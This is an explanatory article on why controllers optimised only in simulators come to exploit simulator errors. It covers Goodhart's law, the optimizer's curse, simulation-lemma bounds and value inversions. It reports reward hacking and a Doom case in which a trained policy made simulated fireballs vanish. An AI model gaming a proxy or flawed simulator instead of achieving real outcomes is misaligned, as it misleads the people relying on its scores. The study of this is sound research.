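# Self-improving controllers trained only on simulated feedback: how they come to optimise a proxy, and how feedback from real outcomes has been used to correct them

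## The controller, the simulator and the missing feedback

A controller is a rule that turns what a system observes into what the system does. A thermostat, for example, reads a temperature and switches a boiler on or off, while a more elaborate controller moves a robot's legs. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward, call a controller a policy. Engineers can write a policy by hand or have a computer search for one by trying candidates in a simulator and keeping whichever scores best. The simulator stands in for the real system on which the policy will eventually run. It may consist of hand-written physics, or it may be a neural network that has learned to predict what happens next (a "world model", as in Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* of 2018).

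This method's weakness is that the score comes only from the simulator. If results from deployment are never fed back into the learning process, there is no evidence to correct the simulator's errors, and further search may raise the simulated score while real performance falls.

The process fits into a few lines:

```
repeat:
    candidate = modify(policy)                         # propose
    score = total reward of candidate in simulator     # run and score
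    if score > best: policy, best = candidate, score   # keep the better one
    every so often: deploy(policy)                     # the real system
        # <-- real outcomes would enter here, and do not
```

Many practical training methods compute which small change to the policy would raise the score, instead of guessing as the sketch does. They may run the first lines millions of times for each deployment, but they have the same gap. Outcome feedback means data on what happened after a policy went into use, provided that a person or program then uses the data to change the policy, the simulator or the score. A learning loop is closed if it receives outcome feedback and open if it doesn't.

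### Two loops

Control engineers already use the words "open loop" and "closed loop" for something else, which invites confusion. A walking robot may read its joint angles and its tilt fifty times a second and correct every step accordingly. To a control engineer this is closed-loop control. The robot's learning loop can still be open. When the robot falls, somebody picks it up, and the next version of its policy comes out of the same simulator as the last one, with the same idea of how slippery floors are. The two properties are independent, and all four combinations exist:

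| | Learning loop open | Learning loop closed |
|---|---|---|
| **No sensing while acting** | A sprinkler timer with settings from a rainfall simulation | The same timer, if a gardener inspects the lawn each spring and changes the settings |
| **Sensing while acting** | A walking robot with a policy from simulation only | A walking robot whose falls go back into its training |

Some cases are borderline. A robot that estimates the friction of the floor as it walks and adjusts its gait is still only sensing, because its rule for choosing actions does not change. The learning loop stays open. An engineer who watches the robot fall and then edits the friction value in the simulator has closed the loop, though slowly and informally. Measurements taken before training, such as the weight of each leg, do not count as outcome feedback because they describe the robot, not the effects of a policy.

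Two quantities are needed to state the problem. The real return of a policy π is the total reward that it earns on average in the real system over a run of T steps:

J(π) = E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

The simulated return, Ĵ(π), is the same average when the simulator produces the events and the rewards. The difference Ĵ(π) − J(π) is the simulator's error for that policy. This error depends on the policy as well as the simulator, since a simulator can be accurate for a slow walk and badly wrong for a sprint. An open learning loop has access only to Ĵ, so when the score rises, there is no way to tell from within the loop whether J has risen or the error has grown. There is also no way to detect a value inversion, which is a pair of policies that Ĵ and J rank in opposite orders.

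### Why designers leave the loop open

Designers have good reason to rely on simulated feedback, because real trials are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *World-Action Models for Robot Learning and Control* (Lu, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that learn to predict the effects of their actions, distinguishes three ways of applying reinforcement learning to a robot. Training in a conventional simulator gives the learning program a reward at every moment and facts that no sensor on the real robot could supply, such as the exact position of every object, but there is a gap between simulation and reality. Training on the physical robot removes this gap but requires considerable interaction time and carries considerable safety risks. Training inside a learned world model requires fewer physical trials, but the model may be biased.

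Real tests cost far more than simulated ones because improving a design takes many trials. David Manheim (2019), in *What does Optimization Mean, Again?*, illustrates this with rocket design. To learn from real tests which way to change a design, engineers would have to build many rockets that differ slightly in a few dimensions and compare how they fly. With a simulator, they can make the same comparison in seconds.

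Learning on the job is also a problem because the usual training method for neural networks can make performance dramatically worse for a while before improving it, as Abram Demski points out in *Selection vs Control*, an essay on two kinds of optimisation. Such a decline is hard to accept on a website with live users, and even harder to accept in a robot on a staircase. In a simulator it does no harm.

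### Goodhart's law

The designer wants J but optimises the simulated return, Ĵ, as a proxy. The economist Charles Goodhart warned about proxies in 1975, writing about British monetary policy that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" when policymakers try to use it as a means of control. The better-known version, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, is that a measure which becomes a target ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms that can cause this collapse and often occur together. Its examples come mostly from policy and measurement, but each mechanism has a counterpart in control.

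In the **regressional** case, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for favourable noise. Suppose a program scores a thousand gaits for a walking robot, and the simulator's errors are independent of the gaits' real quality. The top-scoring gait is probably good, but its score is probably also too high. If real quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width, a gait that scores ten points above average is on average only five points above average in reality. The top-scoring gait is still the best choice among the thousand. Repeating the simulated runs averages out random variation between runs but does not reduce the simulator's error about that gait. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

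An **extremal** failure occurs when selection pushes the system into a region where the old relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. The model may have been too simple from the start. For example, a simulator for a racing drone can leave out air drag, which hardly matters near a hover. But a search for the fastest lap moves towards speeds at which drag matters a great deal, so the winning policy depends on speeds the real drone cannot reach. Or the world may behave differently beyond some point. A wing's lift grows with its angle to the oncoming air until the wing stalls. If the simulator keeps increasing lift past that angle, the policy with the best simulated climb will stall the real aircraft. Manheim suggests treating scores that are extreme compared with those of most options, and inputs of extreme size, as warning signs. He does not think a long search alone indicates trouble,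 since the search may only have been inefficient.

In the **causal** case, the controller's own action breaks the relation between the proxy and the goal. For example, a wind farm's simulator might replay wind speeds from past records. In simulation, every turbine can extract as much energy as possible without slowing the wind that reaches the turbine behind it. In reality, the front row slows the air for the rows behind. The records were correct, but they stopped applying once the controller acted on them. Manheim and Garrabrant, who also use windmills as an example, add that under such conditions an extreme intervention can achieve less than a moderate one.

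In the **adversarial** case, other agents respond to the proxy with aims of their own. For example, a controller might balance a building's electricity demand by paying tenants to use less than their usual amount. The simulated tenants save power, but real tenants might run their heaters harder in the weeks before to raise their "usual amount". Manheim and Garrabrant call this a Cobra effect, after the (possibly invented) story that a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India led people to breed cobras.

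Regressional and extremal failures can arise whenever a controller searches for high values of an imperfect score. The other two arise when the world reacts to the controller's actions, so they appear in simulation only if the simulator's makers modelled that reaction.

### When maximising a proxy does harm

Designers should still use proxies, because they could not build much without them. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that a proxy allows decisions where the true value is too complicated to measure, so we need to explain under which conditions maximising it leads to bad outcomes. He uses a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020, in which the state of the world is a list of features, all of them good to have. True value depends on every feature and the proxy only on some. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means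 less of another.

A small example of Neth's shows how optimising a proxy can reduce true value. It has two features, x and y, which can stand for a robot's walking speed and the steadiness of its gait, in arbitrary units. True value is x + y, the proxy is x, neither feature can fall below zero, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. True value is highest, at about 6.64, when x and y are both about 3.32. Suppose the process starts at x = 3 and y = 3, where true value is 6, and maximises speed. Speed can first rise to about 3.58 without reducing steadiness, which raises true value to 6.58. After that, each gain in speed requires a larger loss of steadiness, so true value falls while the proxy keeps rising, until the process ends at x = 4.25 and y = 0 with a true value of 4.25.

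With a start at x = 2 and y = 2, however, the same end point is an improvement, from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore distinguishes two conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every best feasible state keeps at least one of the features that the proxy ignores above its minimum. In that case maximising the proxy misses the optimum, though it may still be better than doing nothing. Actual Balance, which is more demanding, holds if some ignored feature is above its minimum at the start and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than at the start. This implies that a controller whose policy already works reasonably well has more to lose from further optimisation than one with a poor policy.

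The results describe the long run, without uncertainty, and they fit best where a simulator leaves something out, such as wear on the joints. They are less informative about a simulator that includes everything but gets some of the physics wrong, where the distribution of the errors matters. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimising general-purpose AI, summarises results on the "tails" of distributions, meaning how often very large values occur. If outstanding policies are more common than huge errors (the goal has the heavier tail), selecting hard on the proxy remains useful, which the literature calls benign Goodhart. If huge errors are more common, the top of the ranking fills with policies that rank highly only because the simulator overrates them. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. A designer with an open learning loop will also have trouble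 finding out which case applies, because the loop lacks the real outcomes that would show how large the errors are.

The same difficulty affects the least demanding remedy that Neth considers, which he calls "chill optimization". The designer maximises the proxy, monitors whether true value is rising or falling, and stops when it falls. This requires knowing only the direction of change in true value, rather than its exact level, but an open learning loop does not provide the direction either.

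### Does the law apply to controllers?

There has been some dispute about whether Goodhart's law is about controllers at all. The dispute starts from the distinction between selection and control in Demski's essay. A search algorithm performs selection when it constructs an option, has it evaluated and tries another. Earlier attempts do not affect the quality of later ones, and only the final choice counts. Demski's example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which gets only one path and cannot go back, and whose every decision changes what is possible afterwards. He does not define the distinction formally and says he is still somewhat confused about it.

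Manheim took up the distinction in a series of posts, arguing that regressional and extremal failures are mainly a danger in selection, whereas causal failures matter more in control, where nobody can reset the world after a mistake. A commenter proposed reserving Goodhart's law for selection, with a possible exception for the causal type. The commenter reasoned that a selection process has an explicit score, which can be compared with what the designers wanted. A thermostat or a missile guidance rule need not contain any score. Observers infer a goal from watching what it steers towards, so it is unclear which quantity is the proxy and which is the real goal. If a controller does contain a score, because it plans ahead with a model, then it is running a selection process internally and the law applies to that part. The commenter called these thoughts vague and only weakly endorsed, and after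 Manheim's reply backed off from the claim that the categories should not be applied to controllers, but maintained that applying them there is more complicated.

Even in its original form, the objection does little to defend a controller trained in a simulator. On the staircase, the controller is a control process that gets one attempt and may contain no score. Before that, it was one of very many candidates in a search, and it was selected because its Ĵ was the highest. Demski himself notes that effective controllers very often come from a search, and his example is a robot's neural network that gets its training signal from a physics simulation. That search has the explicit score, the intended goal and the possible difference between them that the objection requires. The finished policy can carry the errors in the simulated return without pursuing that return, because it executes the habits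 that the simulator rewarded.

Training by small successive improvements does not change this. Manheim places gradient descent, the standard method of this kind, somewhere between selection and control because it moves through the space of options step by step, but he counts nearly all its actual uses as selection. He also identifies the use of a model in place of real tests as one source of over-optimisation. The model may be too simple, or may stop applying in the region that the search reaches. It may also get a causal relationship wrong, and more simulation will not reveal that mistake. Real tests can miss problems too. A search that minimises a rocket's weight can produce one that passes all its test flights and then breaks in conditions that the tests did not cover.

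## Why the simulated score and the real score part

A simple example is a machine with one setting, its speed u. Each unit of speed adds output worth 10, but wear on the parts costs u², so the real return is J = 10u − u². The simulator's engineers measured wear on a lightly loaded machine and set its cost too low, so the simulated return is Ĵ = 10u − 0.4u².

| Speed u | Simulated return Ĵ | Real return J | Error Ĵ − J |
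|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.4 | 16 | 2.4 |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 15 |
| 8 | 54.4 | 16 | 38.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 12.5 | 62.5 | −31.25 | 93.75 |

A program can improve the speed in small steps by changing u in proportion to the slope of the simulated return, 10 − 0.8u. If it starts at u = 2 and adds a quarter of the slope each time, the speed goes to 4.1, 5.8, 7.1, 8.2 and so on towards 12.5, where the slope is zero. Simulated return rises at every step. Real return rises from 16 to about 24 in the first two steps, then falls, and is negative from the seventh step. The update doesn't use the real return, J, so the calculation stays the same when the speed passes 5. A faster computer would only reach 12.5 sooner. Stopping after the second step would have kept real return close to its maximum (early stopping comes up again under "Limiting the damage without real outcomes").

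The search goes wrong because the simulator's error grows with speed, not because of the error's size. Between 5 and 12.5, the error grows faster than the real return falls. If the simulator instead overstated the return by 100 at every speed, the slope would be correct and the search would settle at 5.

Not every error of this kind does harm. If the simulator's wear coefficient is c instead of 0.4, the search ends at u = 5/c, where the real return is 25 − 25(1/c − 1)². With c = 0.9, this is only 0.3 below the maximum of 25. A designer who starts at u = 2 gains from the simulator as long as c is above 0.625, so the simulator can miss more than a third of the wear and still be worth using. Overstating the wear is safer still, because underrating a good policy only makes the search pass it over, while overrating a bad one draws the search towards it. With c = 1.5, the search ends at a speed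 of 3.3, where the simulator predicts a return of 16.7 and the real machine earns 22.2.

### Selection among noisy scores

The regressional case of Goodhart's law, in which selection favours options whose errors happen to be positive, can occur even when the simulator has no systematic bias. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) studied a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that for any option named in advance the error averages zero. In their simplest case, every option is really worth 0, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. With three options, the highest estimate averages 0.85, even though the chosen option is worth 0. With ten options the average is 1.54, and the same calculation gives about 2.5 for 100 options and 3.2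 for 1,000.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that also covers options of unequal value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the estimate for the truly best option, because it won, and its true value is at most as high. The winner's overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero, so the winner's average overestimate cannot be negative.

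This effect alone makes the chosen policy's real score fall short of its simulated score, but it doesn't make real performance decline, and the search improves performance if the policies differ in quality. Smith and Winkler also considered three options worth −Δ, 0 and +Δ. When Δ equals one standard deviation of the error, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time, against 33% by chance, and overestimates the winner by 0.54 on average. When Δ is three standard deviations, the figures are 98% and 0.07. (The overestimates come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. The original article gave the first as 0.22, which made the curse appear to fade much faster than it does as Δ grows.) *Valuing Winners* (2026), an analysis of randomised experiments, also separates the overestimate of the selected option from regret, the loss from picking the wrong one, and finds that the best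 statistical correction depends on which the decision-maker wants to reduce.

However, noise is harmless only when the errors are about equally large for all candidates. If untried policies have the noisiest scores, noise does make real performance decline as the search widens. Suppose a robot has one well-tested gait, with a real return of 1 that the simulator scores exactly, and some untried gaits, each with a real return of 0 and a score whose error has a standard deviation of 1. A single untried gait outscores the tested one 16% of the time. At least one of ten does so 82% of the time, and at least one of a hundred almost always. The expected real return therefore falls from 0.84 to 0.18 to almost exactly 0, although every score is unbiased.

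### Where the simulator has no data

A simulator's errors are usually largest for untried policies. Engineers fit the simulator, by hand or by training, to data from policies that have already run. A new policy is useful only if it does something different, which takes the system to states that the data do not cover, where the simulator has to extrapolate. In the speed example, the wear figure was nearly right for the slow machine on which the engineers measured it.

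*A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) shows that the error in a policy's simulated return depends on how wrong the simulator is at the states and actions the policy reaches in the real system. Accuracy on the old data carries over only if the data cover those states and actions. If the new policy reaches each combination of state and action at most C times as often as it occurs in the data, the simulator's average one-step error under that policy is at most C times its average error on the data. A simulator that is wrong 1% of the time on its data could then be wrong up to 50% of the time for a policy with C = 50. If the policy reaches a state that never occurs in the data, no finite C exists and the guarantee no longer holds. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a related bound that combines the model's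 error on the data with the divergence between the new policy and the policy that collected them. The usual accuracy test, on recordings that engineers set aside from the same source, measures only the error on the data.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) indicates how large the resulting illusion of improvement can be for policies that assign treatments, discounts or places to individuals. Researchers in this field often fit a model to past cases, use it to choose a better policy, and then report the improvement a model predicts. In the journal *Management Science*, 53 of 55 papers reporting improvements from such policies over the past decade relied on this kind of evaluation.

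Bastani and colleagues tested the method on matching refugees to cities. They built a synthetic data set that closely resembles the real setting, except that no assignment policy can raise employment above the level random assignment achieves. The method still produced stable estimates of gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee matching range from 22% to 75%.

The papers' usual defences did not prevent this. One is to split the data, choosing the policy with a model fitted to one half and scoring it with a model fitted to the other. This removes the optimizer's curse if each model's errors are pure noise, since a policy that one model overrates by chance is no more likely to be overrated by the other. It doesn't remove errors that the models share. In the speed example, a second team that measured wear on another lightly loaded machine would also get 0.4. Flexible models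 such as random forests also share errors because of regularisation, which pulls their predictions towards simpler ones to keep them from fitting noise. Bastani and colleagues show that the resulting bias can be small and stable on the historical data but become large when cases are assigned as a new policy would assign them.

The true effect in Bastani and colleagues' experiment was zero, so it shows that predicted gains can be false, but not that the policies cause harm. It also does not settle whether the real refugee programmes work. After they shared their critique, the group behind one of the matching algorithms produced new estimates without a model of outcomes, and these established gains. Such estimates use the real outcomes of past cases in which a random assignment happened to match the new policy's choice, information that an open learning loop does not take in.

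### Small errors over a long run

A simulator predicts one step at a time and starts each prediction from the last predicted state, so errors can build up. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this the compounding error phenomenon, which researchers have also observed outside reinforcement learning. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in 2002, is the standard bound on how far these errors can separate the simulated and real returns of any one policy.

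The lemma uses a slightly different total reward from the fixed run of T steps in the first section. A reward that arrives t steps ahead counts with the weight γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. This is equivalent to a run that ends with probability 1 − γ after each step, so the average length of a run is h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, the effective horizon. With γ = 0.9, for example, h is 10. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, so that no policy can earn more than h in total. Finally, let δ be the simulator's worst one-step error, meaning the largest share of probability that it puts on the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If the simulator has the rewards right, then

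|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ δ · h · (h − 1).

The horizon enters twice because there are about h occasions for a mistake, and each mistake can spoil the rewards of all the steps that follow. For long horizons, though, this bound is useless, as it can exceed the largest possible return. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced the excess to the usual proof, which goes on adding δ of misplaced probability at each step even after it has misplaced all there is. They tracked instead how much the simulated and real distributions still overlap, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps. This improves the bound to

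|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ δ · h · (h − 1) / (1 + δ · (h − 1)).

Lobel and Parr also give a case that reaches this bound, so no better bound is possible from δ and h alone. The case can be described with a robot that earns 1 for every step it stays on its feet and nothing after a fall, and that cannot get up again. The robot never falls in the simulator, but in reality it has a 1% chance of falling at each step, so the simulator's prediction of the next state has a 99% chance of being right each time.

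| Effective horizon h | Simulated return | Real return | Difference (the improved bound) | Original bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 | 9,990 |

Errors in the reward add up more slowly. If the simulated reward is off by at most 0.01 at each step, the total over h steps is off by at most 0.01h, which is 1 for a horizon of 100 steps.

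The *Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* describes the error as growing with the square of the horizon h, while Jiang describes it as growing in proportion to h. They differ because the survey measures the error in single rewards and Jiang measures it as a share of the largest possible return. Jiang adds that linear growth is generally the best possible for methods that learn from single steps, including many that use no simulator. He therefore thinks compounding does not explain why simulators in particular have a bad reputation.

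The lemma concerns one policy in two systems, whereas a designer wants to know what is lost by optimising in the wrong one. Lobel and Parr connect the two questions by adding and subtracting the same terms. Write π* for the policy that is best in reality and π̂ for the one that is best in the simulator. Then

J(π*) − J(π̂) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π̂)] + [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest simulated return. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the simulator's errors on the two policies, which is at most twice the lemma's bound. In the speed example, the brackets are −15, −22.5 and +93.75. They sum to 56.25, which is the drop from 25 to −31.25. The whole loss comes from the simulator's error at the speed the search selected. The simulator also overrates the best speed, which slightly reduces the loss.

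### Value inversions

A search compares policies, so its result depends on whether Ĵ puts them in the right order. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls two reward functions, such as a proxy and the true reward, hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom, and none for the kitchen, never reverses the true order of two policies, but a proxy that gives a point only for the attic does, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much.

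In reward hacking the robot's world is right and the reward is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same definition to a simulator that has the right reward and the wrong dynamics. Let T and T′ be two transition models, that is, two sets of probabilities for what happens next after each action in each state. They are exploitable, relative to a task and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

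J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π).

If T is reality and T′ is the simulator, this is a value inversion, like the one between speeds 5 and 8 in the example. The definition has two uninteresting exceptions. A model is trivial if every policy earns the same in it, and two models are equivalent if all policies rank in the same order in both.

The paper's main theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. On such a set, any two models that are neither trivial nor equivalent rank some pair of policies in opposite orders.

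A case with only three speeds, 0, 2 and 5, shows why inversions are so hard to avoid. Their real returns are 0, 16 and 25, and their simulated returns are 0, 18.4 and 40, so the simulator ranks them correctly. Speed 2 earns 64% of what speed 5 earns in reality, but only 46% in the simulator. Now suppose a policy can pick a speed at random at the start of each run. A policy that runs at speed 5 with a probability of 55% and otherwise stands still has a simulated return of 22, above the 18.4 of speed 2, but a real return of 13.75, below the 16 of speed 2. Any probability between 46% and 64% gives an inversion. To rule out inversions, the simulated return of speed 2 must be exactly 64% of the way from that of speed 0 to that of speed 5, so any error in this spacing allows one. Skalse and colleagues used this argument to prove their result for policies that can randomise over whole runs, and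 the 2026 paper applies the same argument to transition models.

Most controllers do not toss a coin at the start and stick to the result. They have fixed action probabilities for each state, and for these the proof uses gradients. At any policy, the gradient of J is the direction of change that raises real return fastest, and the gradient of Ĵ does the same for simulated return. Unless the two point in exactly the same direction, there is some direction in which Ĵ rises while J falls. A small step that way, and a small step the opposite way, give an inverting pair. An inversion is absent only if the gradients agree in direction at every policy in the open subset. In that case, the paper proves, J and Ĵ rank all policies identically, including those outside the subset. The reason is that the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behaviour of such a function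 on any small region determines it everywhere. (The speed example escapes this last step. Its slopes agree below u = 5 and disagree above, which is possible because speed there is one continuous setting and not a set of action probabilities.)

Considering only good policies does not avoid the problem, because the theorem also covers the set of all policies whose return is within a fixed distance of the best, however small that distance. It also covers the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

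The theorem establishes that an inverting pair exists, but not that a search will find it or that the loss will be large. With the speeds 0, 2 and 5, the search for the highest simulated return ends at speed 5, which really is best, so the inverted pair lower down is harmless. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason. They remark that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to come across a policy that solves climate change, so it hardly matters that the dishwashing reward would rank such a policy low. They worry more about a simple policy with high true reward and a middling proxy reward. Speed 5 is one example. A search can pass through such a policy early on, while both scores are rising, and the designers then come to trust the proxy just before the scores diverge.

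*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, replaces the definition with one closer to practical harm. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under some reference policy, but the policy that maximises the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. With u = 2 as the reference policy, the true return is 16. Maximising the simulated score with a wear coefficient of 0.4 gives a true return of −31.25, which meets the second condition. With a coefficient of 0.9, it gives 24.7, so that proxy is not hackable under this definition, even though it ranks some pairs of speeds, such as 5 and 5.5, in the wrong order.

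The theorem applies only to policy sets that contain an open subset, which is possible only if the action probabilities in each state can vary independently. They cannot in a walking controller with a dozen adjustable numbers and thousands of possible states, so the theorem does not apply to it, and whether its simulator ranks two policies in the wrong order depends on the case. The proofs also assume a finite number of states and actions.

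For finite sets of policies, reward hacking and model exploitation differ. Skalse and colleagues proved that for any true reward and any finite policy set, there is a nontrivial proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward but never ranks two policies in the opposite order. The 2026 paper found that the proof needs one further, easily met condition. The proof gradually changes the true reward into one that reverses the order of some pair of policies. Just before the reversal, there must be a reward that makes two policies tie, and a tie does not count as a reversal. No such general construction exists for transition models, because their numbers must be probabilities that add up to one and the return does not depend on them linearly.

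*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* presents it as bad news that a finite set of policies does not guarantee a safe but imperfect simulator, but its counterexample is less alarming than that suggests. The example has two states, each with one action that earns a reward of 1, and three policies, which take the rewarded action in both states, in one of them, or in neither. No "interesting" safe simulator exists for these policies because their order is the same whatever the transition probabilities, so every possible simulator ranks them correctly. It remains an open question which conditions on a task and a finite set of policies guarantee a safe but imperfect simulator.

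### The safe horizon

Tiny inversions do no damage, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also asks when large ones are impossible. Two models are ε-exploitable if they disagree about some pair of policies by more than ε each, so that π is better by more than ε in reality and worse by more than ε in the simulator. In that case the simulator's errors on the two policies must total more than 2ε, and at least one of them exceeds ε. If the simulation lemma keeps every error at or below ε, then no such pair exists. Solving Lobel and Parr's bound for the horizon at which it equals ε gives the safe horizon:

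H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the effective horizon is at most H, no policy set contains an inversion larger than ε. If ε = 1, the reward of a single perfect step, and the simulator has δ = 0.01, then the square root is √(0 + 400) = 20, so H = (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. A robot that acts fifty times a second completes 11 steps in about a fifth of a second.

Longer horizons require much more accurate simulators. With ε = 1 the formula reduces to 1 + 1/√δ, so extending the safe horizon from 11 steps to 101 requires reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001. The requirement is this steep partly because ε stays fixed while the total return grows. A designer who instead tolerates inversions of up to a tenth of the largest possible return can plan 12 steps ahead with δ = 0.01 and 112 with δ = 0.001.

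The safe horizon is exact for the worst case, in which a robot has a safe action and a risky one that leads to a dead end with probability δ, and the simulator swaps the two. The search is certain to find this error. With δ = 0.01 and a horizon of 11, the policy that looks best in the simulator earns 10 in reality instead of 11.

Ordinary cases can be far from the worst. The paper gives examples with three states and a horizon of 10, comparing policies that differ in a single number. In one pair of models, δ was 0.81 and the largest inversion 0.66. In another, δ was lower, at 0.64, but the largest inversion was 4.35. The theoretical limits were 8.79 and 8.52. A third simulator, made by blending the true probabilities with uniform ones, had δ = 0.14 and inverted nothing. The worst one-step error thus says little about how badly a given simulator will mislead, and low prediction error does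 not by itself guarantee the right ranking. (The mismatch between training a simulator to predict and wanting it to rank policies comes up again under "Correcting the simulator from real outcomes".)

The formula is also hard to use in practice because it requires knowing δ, which is a maximum over all states and actions, including those with no data. For many simulators of physical systems, δ is 1, its largest possible value. A simulator that predicts exactly one next state puts all its probability on a wrong state if it places a foot a millimetre from where it really lands. The safe horizon is then 1 + ε, or two steps with ε = 1.

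The natural measure of error for such simulators is the distance between the predicted and the real state, which is also what engineers usually train a simulator to minimise. Jiang argues that the trouble with learned simulators often starts with this measure, before any errors compound. A small distance does not guarantee a small error in the sense of the simulation lemma. Suppose a ball bounces left or right with equal probability. The single prediction with the smallest average squared distance is the middle, where the ball never goes. Jiang cites work by Erik Talvitie in which models trained on screen images produced configurations that the real system could never show, after which errors often accumulated badly.

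A small distance is good enough if nearby states have nearly the same value. This holds in classical linear control problems, where the method works in theory and in practice, but it fails for a foot at the edge of a stair, where a centimetre separates a step from a fall. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) gives a bound for smooth systems that predict exactly one next state:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| ≤ ε_rew / (1 − γ) + ε_dyn · γ L_r (1 + L_π) / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ L_f (1 + L_π))].

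Here ε_rew and ε_dyn are the one-step errors in the reward and in the predicted state. L_f is the largest factor by which one step of the dynamics can magnify a small difference, and L_r and L_π are the corresponding factors for the reward and for the policy's reaction to what it observes. The bound holds only if γ L_f (1 + L_π) is below 1.

The effect of a given error therefore depends partly on the policy. Suppose γ = 0.9, L_f = 0.5 and L_r = 1. For a policy with L_π = 0.5, the bound multiplies the state error by about 42. For a policy that reacts twice as sharply, with L_π = 1, the factor is 180, and above an L_π of about 1.2 there is no bound. Unless the designer penalises sharp reactions, a search may well arrive at them while raising Ĵ, and the possible error then grows during training even though the simulator has not changed.

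## What happened when simulation-trained controllers were tested

The bounds in the last section limit how large a simulator's errors can be, but they don't show how often a search actually ends at a policy that fails. Measuring that requires running policies both in the simulator and in the system it stands for, and reporting both scores. Three studies did this in detail, with a computer game, a walking robot and a wheeled robot, though only the wheeled robot was a physical machine.

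### A game without fireballs

Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, trained a controller for a scenario of the video game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs that monsters shoot from across a room. The score is the number of time steps the player survives. A run lasts at most 2,100 steps, or about a minute, and an average score above 750 over 100 runs counts as solving the task.

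The simulator was built entirely from recordings of 10,000 runs in which a program made random moves. One neural network learned to compress each picture into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. The controller had only 1,088 adjustable numbers. A search algorithm adjusted them to maximise survival time inside the second network's predictions, and the controller played the real game only after this training.

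In early experiments, the search found a policy whose movements stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing in some runs. If a fireball began to form, the player's movements made it vanish, which is impossible in Doom. Ha and Schmidhuber give two reasons. The policy reached states far from the training data, where the simulator was wrong. The controller also received the predicting network's internal state as an input, much as if a player could read the game's memory, which made it easier for the search to find movements that manipulated the simulation.

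Their remedy was to make the simulator more random. The second network outputs a probability distribution over what comes next, made up of several separate bell curves, and the simulator draws the next state from it. Separate curves suit events that either happen or don't, such as a monster firing. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how random the draw is. Low values keep the simulator close to the most probable outcome, and high values make unlikely outcomes more frequent. Ha and Schmidhuber trained controllers at five temperatures and ran each in the real game 100 times:

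| Temperature τ | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random play | – | 210 ± 108 |
| Best earlier entry on a public leaderboard | – | 820 ± 58 |

The results at the two lowest temperatures have a simpler cause than exploitation, though they look like the most extreme case of it. At τ = 0.1, the simulator never produces the outcomes in which a fireball forms, so the monsters never shoot, whatever the player does. Almost every policy gets a nearly perfect score, which makes the simulator close to the trivial model described in the last section, and the scores can't guide a search towards better policies. The resulting controller did about as well in the real game as random play.

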